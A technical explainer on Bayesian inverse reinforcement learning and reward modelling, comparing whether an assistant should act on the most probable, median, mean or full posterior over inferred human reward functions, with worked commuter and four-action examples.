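# Acting on inferred human preferences: the most probable estimate, the centroid, the mean or the whole posterior

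## Inferring preferences and choosing what to act on

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. Economists do something similar when they infer preferences from purchases. So do language model developers when they ask people which of two answers is better and use the replies to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. The evidence usually leaves many candidate sets of preferences, some more probable than others, but an assistant still has to choose an action. It can act on the most probable candidate, a central one, an average of them all, or the whole distribution. These rules can lead to different actions from the same evidence.

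### States, actions and rewards

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with a change, which is faster if the traveller catches the connection. Suppose the traveller is a commuter, the change saves ten minutes, and a journey-planning assistant on the commuter's phone sees which trains they take and has to recommend others.

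The usual model for such a case is a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, here the station and the time. An action is something the commuter can do in that state, such as boarding or waiting. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, including the chance of missing the connection. A reward function, R, gives each state or action a number for how good it is for the person, perhaps minus one for every minute of travel, with a further deduction for a change of trains. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

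Rewards come in over time, and the model gives later ones less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the discounted return of a journey is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward of the first step, R₁ that of the second, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two steps from now counts for 8.1. The value of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. The formulas below also need Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

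Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online shop whose owner knows the goal is profit and has to find the product suggestions that earn the most. The commuter's assistant has the opposite problem. It sees samples of the policy but isn't given the reward function.

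### From behaviour to a posterior

To reason backwards from behaviour, the assistant needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how a person with given preferences acts. One could assume that people always act optimally, but then a single careless morning would rule out the truth. A common alternative is to treat the person as Boltzmann-rational. Such a person takes better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value times a constant β:

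P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all actions a′ open to the person in state s. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the mistakes disappear.

Evidence can also come as comparisons. The assistant shows the commuter two journeys, X and Y, and asks which is better. The Bradley-Terry model applies the same exponential rule to a choice of two:

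P(X preferred to Y | R) = exp(β G(X)) / (exp(β G(X)) + exp(β G(Y)))

The two returns affect the choice only through their difference. If they are equal, each journey has a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 2 with β = 1, the better journey has an 88 percent chance.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the first of these formulas into a method for IRL. They assume that the person's policy does not change over time, so that the probabilities of the separate observations multiply. Bayes' rule then combines this product, the likelihood, with a prior, the probability that each reward function had before any evidence:

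P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) × P(R)

The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions given the evidence. Computing it exactly is usually too hard because the normalising constant involves every possible reward function. Ramachandran and Amir instead sample from the posterior, which requires only the ratio of the probabilities of two candidate reward functions.

Suppose the assistant considers two reward functions. Under "calm", the direct train is worth one unit more than the route with a change, and under "fast" it is worth one unit less. With β = 1, a calm commuter takes the direct train 73 percent of the time and a fast one 27 percent. If the assistant starts with even odds and sees the commuter take the direct train once, the probability of "calm" rises to 0.73. After three such mornings it is 0.95. If the assistant had started with a probability of 0.20 for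 "calm", the first morning would have raised it to 0.40.

The choice of prior depends on what the designer knows. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution if the designer knows nothing about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution if most states probably have almost no reward, and a beta distribution with peaks at both ends for tasks with a few valuable goals. In a test on adventure games, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states.

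The constant β matters as much. In the commuter's case, an assistant reaches 0.95 confidence after one morning with β set to 3, compared with three mornings at β = 1. If the commuter prefers speed and took the direct train by mistake, the assistant with β = 3 now assigns the true preference a probability of 5 percent. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues prove more generally, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also simulated people of varying reliability in small grid worlds and measured regret, the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy chosen. Setting β too high did much more harm than setting it too low. Fitting β beforehand, on tasks where the experimenters knew the person's goal, worked nearly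 as well as knowing the true β.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that the more informative kind of evidence depended on how reliable the person was, with comparisons more informative about unreliable people and demonstrations about reliable ones.

### Why the posterior stays wide

Even a long record of an expert's behavior does not, in general, reduce the posterior to a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which the expert keeps returning to one state. From there, chance sometimes leads back to the same state and sometimes to one of two others. A high reward at any one of these three states would explain the expert's behavior.

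Ng and Russell had already encountered the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterises the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This feasible set always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, since all policies then earn the same reward. The Boltzmann model rules out this function for anyone who chooses better than at random, because zero reward would make their choices random, but it cannot rule out some others.

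The standard example is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the train case, this might mean a bonus for arriving at the interchange and an equal penalty for leaving it. In the discounted sum over a journey, each bonus cancels the next penalty, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every plan from that state gains or loses the same amount, so neither the commuter's choices nor their Boltzmann probabilities change. R and R′ therefore have the same likelihood whatever the commuter does. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities, however many mornings are observed.

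*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. Optimal behaviour leaves the most undetermined, since many rewards share the same best actions. Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keeps their average the same. Noisy comparisons between complete trajectories still allow a restricted kind of shaping. Noisy comparisons between arbitrary fragments of trajectories determine the reward of every step that can occur.

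A person who never errs in such comparisons would reveal less than one who sometimes does. Perfect answers give only the order of the returns, and doubling every reward doesn't change that order. The rate of mistakes shows how far apart two options are. Skalse and colleagues add that this inference depends heavily on the mistakes following the Boltzmann formula exactly, and there is no reason to expect real people's mistakes to do so.

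Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because the assistant can use any of the remaining candidates if they all lead to the same policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) therefore calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons suffice to infer a reward function that is equivalent in behaviour to the true one. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data meet this standard as long as the assistant acts in the environment where it learned, with the right behavioural model and unlimited data. They also show that the guarantee can fail completely once the dynamics of the environment change. The commuter may take the direct train because they dislike changing, want a seat, or find the ticket cheaper. The assistant can recommend that train without knowing which reason applies, but when the line closes for repairs, each reason favours a different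 substitute.

Real data are also finite, so the posterior includes candidates that further observation would have ruled out. The behavioural model is also always somewhat wrong. For instance, people seem to discount the future hyperbolically, steeply at first and less steeply later, whereas the formula for G uses a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) characterises exactly what remains ambiguous when the observed agent does not discount at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition function can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. This problem is separate from the posterior's width, because a posterior built on a wrong model can be narrow and still give the true reward little probability.

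### Loss functions and the estimates they produce

A designer often wants a point estimate, a single reward function, instead of the whole posterior. The best choice depends on the loss function L(h, a), which measures how bad it is to answer a when the truth is h. Since h is unknown, one averages this loss over the posterior to get the posterior expected loss of a. A Bayes estimator is a rule that picks the answer with the lowest posterior expected loss. The Bayes risk of a rule is its expected loss before any evidence is in, averaged over the prior and all the evidence that might turn up. A rule that picks the best answer for each possible body of evidence also has the lowest Bayes risk. Anyone who reports the most probable value has implicitly chosen a loss function. *Loss functions* (2017), a short set of lecture notes, points out that one always exists, even if the analyst does not acknowledge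 it.

Suppose the assistant is estimating how many extra minutes of travel the commuter would accept to avoid a change of trains. The posterior probabilities are 0.45 for 0 minutes, 0.30 for 5 minutes and 0.25 for 30 minutes. Gutmann (2025) derives the best answer for each of the common loss functions in *Decision making under uncertainty*.

All-or-nothing loss is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for the right one. The expected loss of answering a is then 1 minus the probability of a, which is lowest when a is the most probable value (the mode), here 0 minutes. This answer is usually called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

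Absolute loss is the distance |h − a|. Raising the answer by a minute adds a minute of error if the truth is at or below the answer and removes a minute if the truth is above it. Raising it therefore reduces the expected loss as long as more than half the probability lies above the answer, so the best answer is the median, 5 minutes.

Squared loss is (h − a)². If m is the posterior mean, the expected loss is the variance of h plus (m − a)². The variance doesn't depend on a, and the second term is zero when a = m. The best answer is therefore the mean, 0.30 × 5 + 0.25 × 30 = 9 minutes, which matches none of the three candidates.

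A fourth loss, logarithmic loss, applies to a whole distribution q rather than a single answer. If h is true, the loss is −log q(h), which is large when h has low probability under q. The expected loss is lowest when q is the posterior.

| Loss | Charge for answering a when the truth is h | Best answer | In the commuter's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 if a ≠ h, otherwise 0 | Mode (MAP estimate) | 0 minutes |
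| Absolute | \|h − a\| | Median | 5 minutes |
| Squared | (h − a)² | Mean | 9 minutes |
| Logarithmic | −log q(h), for a named distribution q | The posterior itself | 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 on the three values |

The first row applies directly to a finite list of candidates, but rewards are usually continuous quantities. Any exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero, so every answer would incur the full penalty. Textbooks avoid this by forgiving errors smaller than some tolerance and letting the tolerance shrink to zero. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (Bassett and Deride, 2018) shows by counterexample that the best answer then need not approach the mode, contrary to the usual textbook result. The density in the counterexample has its single highest point at zero, on a sharp spike, and further out a series of ever narrower plateaus whose heights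 approach the spike's. However small the tolerance, an interval that wide on some plateau contains more probability than one around the tip of the spike, so the best answer never approaches zero. The paper also gives conditions on the posterior under which the textbook result holds.

### Estimating a reward function and choosing a policy

All the losses in the table measure an answer's distance from the truth. That is right for some purposes, such as when a biologist modelling an animal's goals wants the reward function itself. But the goal for an assistant is usually to do the right thing, and closeness to the true reward function is a poor guide to that.

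The size of the error in an estimate doesn't determine whether the recommendation is right. In the commuter example, the direct train takes ten minutes longer than the one with a change. If the commuter would accept 9 extra minutes to avoid a change and the assistant estimates 11, the estimate is off by only 2 minutes, but the assistant recommends the wrong train. If the commuter would accept 30 and the assistant estimates 100, the estimate is off by 70 minutes, but the recommendation is correct. Skalse and Abate make the same complaint about measuring the distance between reward functions coordinate by coordinate, because two functions can be close together and lead to very different recommendations, or far apart and lead to similar ones.

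Ramachandran and Amir distinguish the two tasks as reward learning and apprenticeship learning. In apprenticeship learning, they score a policy by how far its value falls short of the best achievable under the true reward function, which is the policy's regret. In the example with the estimate of 11, the regret is one minute. Minimising expected regret is a different problem from minimising expected squared error, although both involve the mean reward function.

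A medical case from Gutmann clearly shows the gap between estimating and acting. A 70-year-old man who may have mild cognitive impairment can either start a programme of training and healthier habits or do nothing. Gutmann measures the losses in years of healthy life. Unmanaged impairment means a loss of 0.038 over the coming year. The programme removes a quarter of that loss, but its inconvenience adds a loss of 0.002 whether or not the man is ill. At the initial 5 in 45 probability of impairment, doing nothing has the lower expected loss, 0.0042 against 0.0051. An online test then raises the probability to two in three, and the programme has the lower expected loss, 0.0209 against 0.0253.

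On these figures, starting the programme is the better choice once the chance of impairment exceeds about 21 percent. A man with a 30 percent chance of impairment is probably healthy but should still start. Replacing the posterior with its most probable value before deciding would have given him the wrong advice, because it discards the 30 percent chance of impairment before the stakes are weighed.

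### An example with four actions

The same conflict appears in a case small enough to check by hand. An assistant has to choose once among four actions, A, B, C and D. The evidence has left three candidate reward functions:

| Candidate | Posterior probability | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.40 | 10 | 7 | 4 | −10 |
| R2 | 0.35 | −10 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| R3 | 0.25 | −10 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

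There are no later steps, so discounting doesn't matter and the value of an action is its reward. The numbers also share one scale, so a 6 under R2 is worth as much to the person as a 6 under R3. Behaviour alone does not justify this assumption.

A is the best action under R1 and the worst under both other candidates. D is the best under R2 and R3, which together hold 0.60 of the probability, and the worst under R1. B is not the best under any candidate, and C yields 4 under all three. Regret differs greatly between mistakes. Choosing A when R2 is true gives a regret of 18, while choosing B when R3 is true gives a regret of 5.

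For this table, each of the four actions is selected by at least one of the rules for acting on a posterior.

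## Acting on the mean of the possible reward functions

The mean reward function averages the three rewards for each action, weighted by the posterior probabilities. For B, the mean is 0.40 × 7 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 5.15. It is −2 for A, 4 for C and 0.3 for D. An assistant that acts on the mean therefore picks B, even though B is not the best action under any of the three candidates.

Ramachandran and Amir prove in their Theorem 3 that an assistant minimizes its expected regret by acting on the mean of the possible reward functions. The theorem also covers policies with many steps. The assistant can therefore plan once, for the mean, instead of testing every policy against every candidate reward function.

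### Why the mean is enough

The proof begins with one fixed policy. The policy and the transition function together determine how often, on average, the person will pass through each state. Let wᵢ be the expected number of visits to state i, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy is then

V(π, R) = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N

where Rᵢ is the reward in state i and N is the number of states. The weights depend on the policy π, the starting state and the transition probabilities, but not on the rewards, so value is a linear function of the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir get the weights from the Bellman equation, V = R + γTV, where T is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. Solving it gives V = (I − γT)⁻¹R, and each row of (I − γT)⁻¹ holds the weights for one starting state.

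Suppose the commuter's policy is to take the route with a change, which means catching the connection 80 percent of the time, and γ is 0.9 per stage. The first train then has weight 1, the interchange 0.9, the connecting train 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648, and a wait on the platform 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162. The reward for the wait is −2 under one candidate and −10 under another that is equally likely, so the wait adds either −0.324 or −1.62 to the value of the policy, an average of −0.972. Using the mean reward of −6 gives the same result, since 0.162 × −6 = −0.972.

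The same thing happens in every state, so for any policy

E[V(π, R)] = w₁E[R₁] + w₂E[R₂] + … + w_N E[R_N] = V(π, E[R])

The expected value of a policy is its value under the mean reward function, so ranking policies by either gives the same order.

The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is V*(R) − V(π, R), where V*(R) is the best value available if R is true. V*(R) does not depend on the chosen policy, so its average over the possible reward functions is the same for every policy. The policy with the highest expected value therefore also has the lowest expected regret. In the four-action example, the best available rewards are 10, 8 and 6, and their probability-weighted average is 8.3, so each action's expected regret is 8.3 minus its expected value.

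| Action | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Regret under R3 | Expected regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 18 | 16 | 10.3 | −2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.15 | 5.15 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4.3 | 4 |
| D | 20 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 0.3 |

B has the highest expected value here because it is close to the best option under each reward function, but maximising the mean doesn't always favour compromises. If A were worth 30 under R1 instead of 10, its expected value would be 6, and the assistant would choose A despite a 60 percent chance of getting −10.

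For this aim, only the mean of the posterior matters. An assistant certain that the four rewards were −2, 5.15, 4 and 0.3 would act exactly like one unsure between R1, R2 and R3. The mean can fail to explain the demonstrations used to infer the posterior, which is one argument for using the most probable candidate instead.

Ramachandran and Amir work with a finite number of states. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, extend the result to continuous states and actions if returns are bounded. They measure a policy by its expected return from a fixed distribution of starting states.

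An assistant can also keep the same mean reward function when the environment changes. New transition probabilities change the weights but not the posterior, so the assistant only has to plan again. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) considers a learner that can choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. The paper shows that if some policy has zero expected regret in each environment of a set, planning for the mean gives an optimal policy in all of them. If the expected regret is above zero, planning for the mean still gives the best choice on the evidence, but that choice may turn out badly, as it may when the commuter's direct line closes.

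### Computing the mean by sampling

The mean of three candidate reward functions can be computed in one line of arithmetic. Ramachandran and Amir allow a continuous range of rewards in every state, and they found no practical formula for the mean in that case, even for a uniform prior. They instead average samples from the posterior. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves around a grid of possible reward functions as follows.

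1. It starts at a random grid point and finds the optimal policy for that reward function.
2. It picks a neighbouring grid point at random as a proposal.
3. It checks whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposed rewards. If another action now looks better in some state, it updates the policy, starting from the old one.
4. It moves to the proposal if the posterior probability there is at least as high. If the probability is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, so it accepts a proposal half as probable half the time.
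5. It returns to step 2.

In the long run, PolicyWalk visits each grid point in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited points approaches the posterior mean. Step 3 saves computation because a small change in the rewards often leaves the optimal policy unchanged or changes it in only a few states.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states, N. The proof assumes that no reward exceeds a constant divided by N. They call this assumption harmless because multiplying the mean by a positive number afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. But the size of the rewards also affects the inference. With tiny rewards and a fixed β, the Boltzmann formula makes every action almost equally likely, so the demonstrations barely change the posterior. Raising β in proportion to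 N would make the demonstrations informative again, but the bound on the number of steps would then grow exponentially with N. The guarantee therefore covers only posteriors that stay close to the prior.

In practice, PolicyWalk slows down quickly as the number of states grows. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) timed it on three gridworlds, which are small maps of squares with a reward on each. Because successive samples resemble each other, the paper reports the time per effective sample, meaning one that carries as much information as an independent draw. PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds with 9 states, 9 seconds with 36 and 246 seconds with 144.

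Their own sampler, ValueWalk, took 0.20, 0.71 and 0.77 seconds on the same maps. It proposes optimal Q-values instead of rewards. Computing Q-values from rewards requires solving a planning problem, but computing rewards from Q-values takes a subtraction, R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[max Q*(s′, a′)]. This calculation is also smooth enough for the sampler to follow the slope of the posterior instead of stepping at random. On the smallest map, the two samplers gave matching posteriors.

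ValueWalk produces samples of Q*, but choosing the action with the highest average Q* across them can give a different answer from planning for the mean reward. Suppose an assistant can stop and collect a reward of 6, or go on to a fork. Under one candidate reward function, the left branch gives a reward of 10 and the right branch gives nothing. Under another, equally likely, the rewards are swapped. Without discounting, going on has an optimal value of 10 under both candidates, so it has a higher average Q* than stopping. But the assistant won't know at the fork which branch gives 10, so it can expect only 5 from going on. If it averages the rewards first and then plans, it will correctly choose to stop, because the mean reward is 5 on each branch. In their tests on control tasks such as balancing a pole, Bajgar and colleagues used a similar shortcut, choosing the action with the highest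 median Q-value. It performed well in those tests, but Theorem 3 does not cover it.

One can also estimate the mean without sampling. Schwarzer and colleagues collect behaviour for tasks whose rewards they already know, and train a neural network to predict the reward of a state from the behaviour. They train it to minimise squared error, so its best prediction is the posterior mean. They prove that the predictions converge to the mean reward function as the data grow, if the network is flexible enough and the training states cover every state a policy might reach. Unlike the samplers, this method needs no formula for how people choose, but the behaviour it is applied to must come from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

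They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. The demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 percent for policies trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate demonstrations made no progress. Most of the method's failures came from regions that the labelled training states did not cover. The network sometimes predicted high rewards there that did not exist, and the policy moved towards those regions.

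### Tests of the mean

Ramachandran and Amir compared their approach with Ng and Russell's IRL algorithm on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. Ng and Russell's algorithm looks for a single reward function that makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin. The demonstrations came from two imperfect simulated agents. One learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk used a uniform prior, although the true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards, and the resulting policies lost substantially less value.

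The experiment does not isolate the benefit of using the mean. Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes an optimal expert, so some of the gain probably comes from allowing for the expert's mistakes. Comparing the mean with the most probable reward function from the same posterior would have been a cleaner test.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) later got less favourable results in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, which compared several methods on random decision processes and mazes, averaging over 100 runs. They ran the PolicyWalk model with a simpler sampler, started from Ng and Russell's solution because other starting points generally did worse. It improved on that solution consistently but only slightly, and on average neither method beat the demonstrator. Their own Bayesian method, which also infers how reliable the demonstrator is, beat the demonstrator in every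 setting. They attribute PolicyWalk's poor results to its restrictive prior. Another possible cause is that the sampler did not explore the whole posterior, since its results depended on where it started. Neither problem would count against Theorem 3, which takes the posterior as given.

More recent results show that planning for the mean reward can fail when the posterior is confidently wrong, because averaging does not correct the error. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues inferred rewards on 100 random maps of 64 squares from five demonstrations of five steps each, then planned for the mean. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best policy under the true rewards gets 100. The mean policy scored 75 with samples from ValueWalk and 71 with their own faster method, which fits a Gaussian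 approximation to the posterior over Q-values. It scored −22 with an older approximation called AVRIL, whose 90 percent intervals contained the true reward in only 52 percent of the squares.

Bajgar and colleagues also scored policies by their expected return under the ValueWalk posterior. The mean policy scored 112, while the policy that was optimal for the true rewards scored 64. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the posterior allowed for bad rewards on the others. The truly optimal policy did not avoid those squares, so it was a poor choice for someone who did not know the true rewards.

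### The claim about every norm

Theorem 3, as published, is stronger than what its proof establishes. A policy has a separate regret for each starting state, and Ramachandran and Amir combine these into a single loss with a p-norm. They raise each regret to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root. With p = 1 the loss is the plain sum. As p grows, the largest regret counts for more, and in the limit only the largest counts. Ramachandran and Amir state that planning for the mean reward function minimises the expected loss for every p.

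The proof shows that the mean policy has the lowest expected regret from each starting state taken separately. This proves the case p = 1, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The same argument covers any weighted sum, such as the expected regret under a fixed distribution of starting states. For larger p, it matters whether the regrets in different states occur under the same candidate reward function, which the separate averages don't capture.

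A counterexample needs only two equally likely reward functions, R4 and R5, and two unconnected states. In state 1 the assistant chooses between actions a and b, and in state 2 between c and d.

| State | Action | Regret under R4 | Regret under R5 | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | b | 2.1 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 2 | c | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | d | 0 | 2.1 | 1.05 |

Under the mean reward function, the best actions are a and c. The policy that picks them has a largest regret of 2 under R4, in state 2, and 2 under R5, in state 1, so its expected largest regret is 2. The policy that picks a and d has no regret under R4 and a largest regret of 2.1 under R5, for an expectation of 1.05. It does better because both of its mistakes fall under R5. The claim already fails at p = 2, where the expected loss is 2 for the policy with a and c and about 1.45 for the policy with a and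 d. At p = 1, the mean policy has the lower expected loss, as it should, with 2 against 2.05.

The correction matters little for most uses. A commuter starts each journey from one station, so the assistant's expected regret is an average over starting points, which the proof covers. Ramachandran and Amir's experiments used p = 1. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used the same sum and noted that it is proportional to the expected loss from a starting state chosen at random. The sum is also an upper bound on the largest loss, but as the example shows, the policy that minimises the sum need not minimise the largest loss. A designer who wants to limit the loss from the worst starting state has to work with the whole posterior.

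### When the mean is not enough

Minimising the largest loss is one of many aims that are not linear in value. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that planning for the expected reward maximises expected return, but this may not be enough where errors are dangerous. They instead seek a policy whose regret stays within a set limit with high probability. In the four-action example, suppose the limit is 2. D meets it under R2 and R3, which have a total probability of 0.60, while B meets it only under R2, which has a probability of 0.35. An assistant with this aim would choose D, even though D has a regret of 20 if R1 is true. Risk-averse aims depart from the mean in the opposite direction, by giving extra weight to bad outcomes such as that one.

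The proof also assumes that the policy leads to the same pattern of visits whichever candidate is true. This assumption fails if the assistant will learn more about the person's preferences, because it can then take one branch if the evidence favours R1 and another if it favours R2. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on michaelcohen's *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2023), similarly argues that uncertainty about a utility function makes a difference only while there is still something to learn about it. When more evidence is coming, asking or waiting can beat every policy that ignores that evidence.

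Acting on the mean reward function can give the wrong expected return if uncertainty about the environment is correlated with uncertainty about the reward. Uncertainty about the environment makes the weights wᵢ uncertain, and the average of wᵢRᵢ equals the average of wᵢ times the average of Rᵢ only if wᵢ and Rᵢ are uncorrelated. The proof by Schwarzer and colleagues explicitly assumes that the reward function and the path through the states are independent.

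Behaviour can easily create such a correlation, because a feature of the environment and a feature of the person may explain the same choice. Suppose the commuter took the direct train on a day when the route with a change would have saved 1 unit of travel. Two explanations are equally likely. Either the connection fails half the time and the commuter counts a missed connection as a loss of 4, or it fails one time in ten and the commuter counts a miss as a loss of 20. The expected loss is 2 in both cases, so if the route with a change would save 3 units today, the commuter should take it. But an assistant that separately averages the chance of a miss and the loss from one gets 30 percent and 12. It then calculates an expected loss of 3.6 and wrongly recommends the direct train.

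If uncertainty about the reward function is independent of uncertainty about the environment, the assistant can still use the mean reward function, but it can't replace the environment with an average one. Suppose a person who enters some state either leaves after one step or stays forever, with equal probability, and the assistant doesn't know which. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the discounted number of visits is 1 or 10, an average of 5.5. In an average environment, where the person stays with probability 0.5 at each step, the number is 1.8.

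Bajgar and colleagues' ValueWalk sampler can draw rewards and transition probabilities together, which preserves any correlation between them. The assistant can then score a policy on each joint sample and average the results. Finding the best policy this way is harder than planning for one reward function in a known environment, even if the search covers only policies that do not change over time, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis note.

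## Acting on the most probable reward function

An assistant can avoid averaging by picking the candidate with the highest posterior probability and planning as if it were true. In the four-action example, that candidate is R1, with a probability of 0.40, and its best action is A. Because the assistant ignores the other two candidates, it chooses A, which has the lowest expected value of the four actions, −2.

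Most systems that learn rewards act on a single best fit. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) note that real-world applications of IRL, such as route planning in Google Maps and driving in heavy traffic, generally learn only a point estimate. A best fit is attractive mainly because it takes much less computation than a whole posterior.

### Finding the peak by gradient ascent

The MAP estimate is the reward function that maximises

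log P(data | R) + log P(R)

The normalising constant of the posterior is the same for every R, so the designer can ignore it and doesn't have to sum or sample over the other reward functions. Gradient ascent starts from some reward function, finds the direction in which the sum rises fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats until the slope is zero.

Suppose the direct train is worth x units more to the commuter than the route with a change. The prior for x is standard normal, β is 1, and the commuter has taken the direct train on three mornings. The slope of the log posterior is then 3(1 − p) − x, where p is the probability that a commuter with this x takes the direct train. The first term comes from the observed choices and is large when they would be surprising. The second comes from the prior, under which values near zero are more probable. At x = 0, p is 0.5 and the slope is 1.5.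 Moving x by half the slope at each step takes it to 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.88, where the two terms almost cancel.

When a policy has many steps, the calculation also needs the slope of Q* with respect to each reward. Choi and Kim show how to compute it in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. As long as the optimal policy stays the same, Q* is a sum of rewards weighted by expected discounted visits, so the slope with respect to each reward is that reward's weight. Q* can have a kink where the optimal policy changes, but Choi and Kim prove that it has a slope almost everywhere.

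They also use this structure to plan less often. For each policy, a set of linear inequalities defines the reward functions that make it optimal. Their algorithm stores every policy it has found together with its inequalities. After each step, it plans again only if the new reward function satisfies none of the stored sets. Storing these results made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

If the posterior has several peaks, the search may stop at a lower one. If the highest peak is flat, the result can also depend on where the search starts. A uniform prior can leave the peak flat because potential shaping doesn't change the likelihood. A Gaussian prior breaks such ties in favour of rewards nearer its mean. For an expert who never errs, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) reduces the problem to finding the reward function closest to the prior mean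 among those that make the expert's policy optimal. This is a convex quadratic program, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak.

### Older algorithms and reward models as best fits

Many IRL algorithms formulated without probability maximise a score with two parts, one for how well a reward function fits the behaviour and one for how much the designer favours that reward function in advance. Choi and Kim treat the first part as a log likelihood and the second as a log prior. Their Theorem 1 states that, under this interpretation, several well-known algorithms compute MAP estimates.

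| Algorithm | What the fit term measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's IRL from sampled trajectories | The expert's value minus the best available value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same gap, sometimes squared | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The learned policy's lead over the expert on the feature where that lead is smallest | Uniform |
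| Policy matching | How closely the predicted action frequencies match the observed ones | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL | The log probability of the observed trajectories, where higher-reward trajectories are exponentially more probable | Uniform |

The match is loose for some rows. A genuine likelihood sums to one over everything the expert might have done, whatever the reward function. The exponential of a gap in value need not, so the resulting "posterior" may not be a distribution anyone should believe. The theorem is still a useful guide to what each algorithm assumes. For example, all but one treat every reward function in the permitted range as equally plausible before observing the expert.

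The reward models used to train language models are also single best fits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field from a statistical perspective, describes the usual procedure. Developers replace a pretrained language model's output layer with one that produces a single score, and adjust all the parameters to maximise the Bradley-Terry likelihood of people's comparisons. They then train the language model to score well on this reward model. Fitting the reward model this way is maximum likelihood estimation, which gives the same answer as MAP estimation with a uniform prior on the parameters. If the developers also penalise large parameters, a common practice called weight decay, they compute a MAP estimate with a Gaussian prior.

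*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard reward model as a special case of a Bayesian one. The Bayesian version averages the probability of each comparison over a distribution of possible scores. The standard version gives each answer one fixed score, so an answer that is certainly mediocre can get the same score as one that may be excellent or terrible. Developers can recover some of the missing information about uncertainty by training an ensemble of reward models.

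With enough comparisons, the difference may not matter. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) notes that in the classical Bradley-Terry setting the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true preference distribution as the data grow.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, give a stronger defence of acting directly on the best fit. It relies on the penalty that developers usually apply when a language model moves away from a reference model π₀, typically the version before this stage of training. With the penalty, the best policy for a reward function R is

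π(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) exp(η R(x, a))

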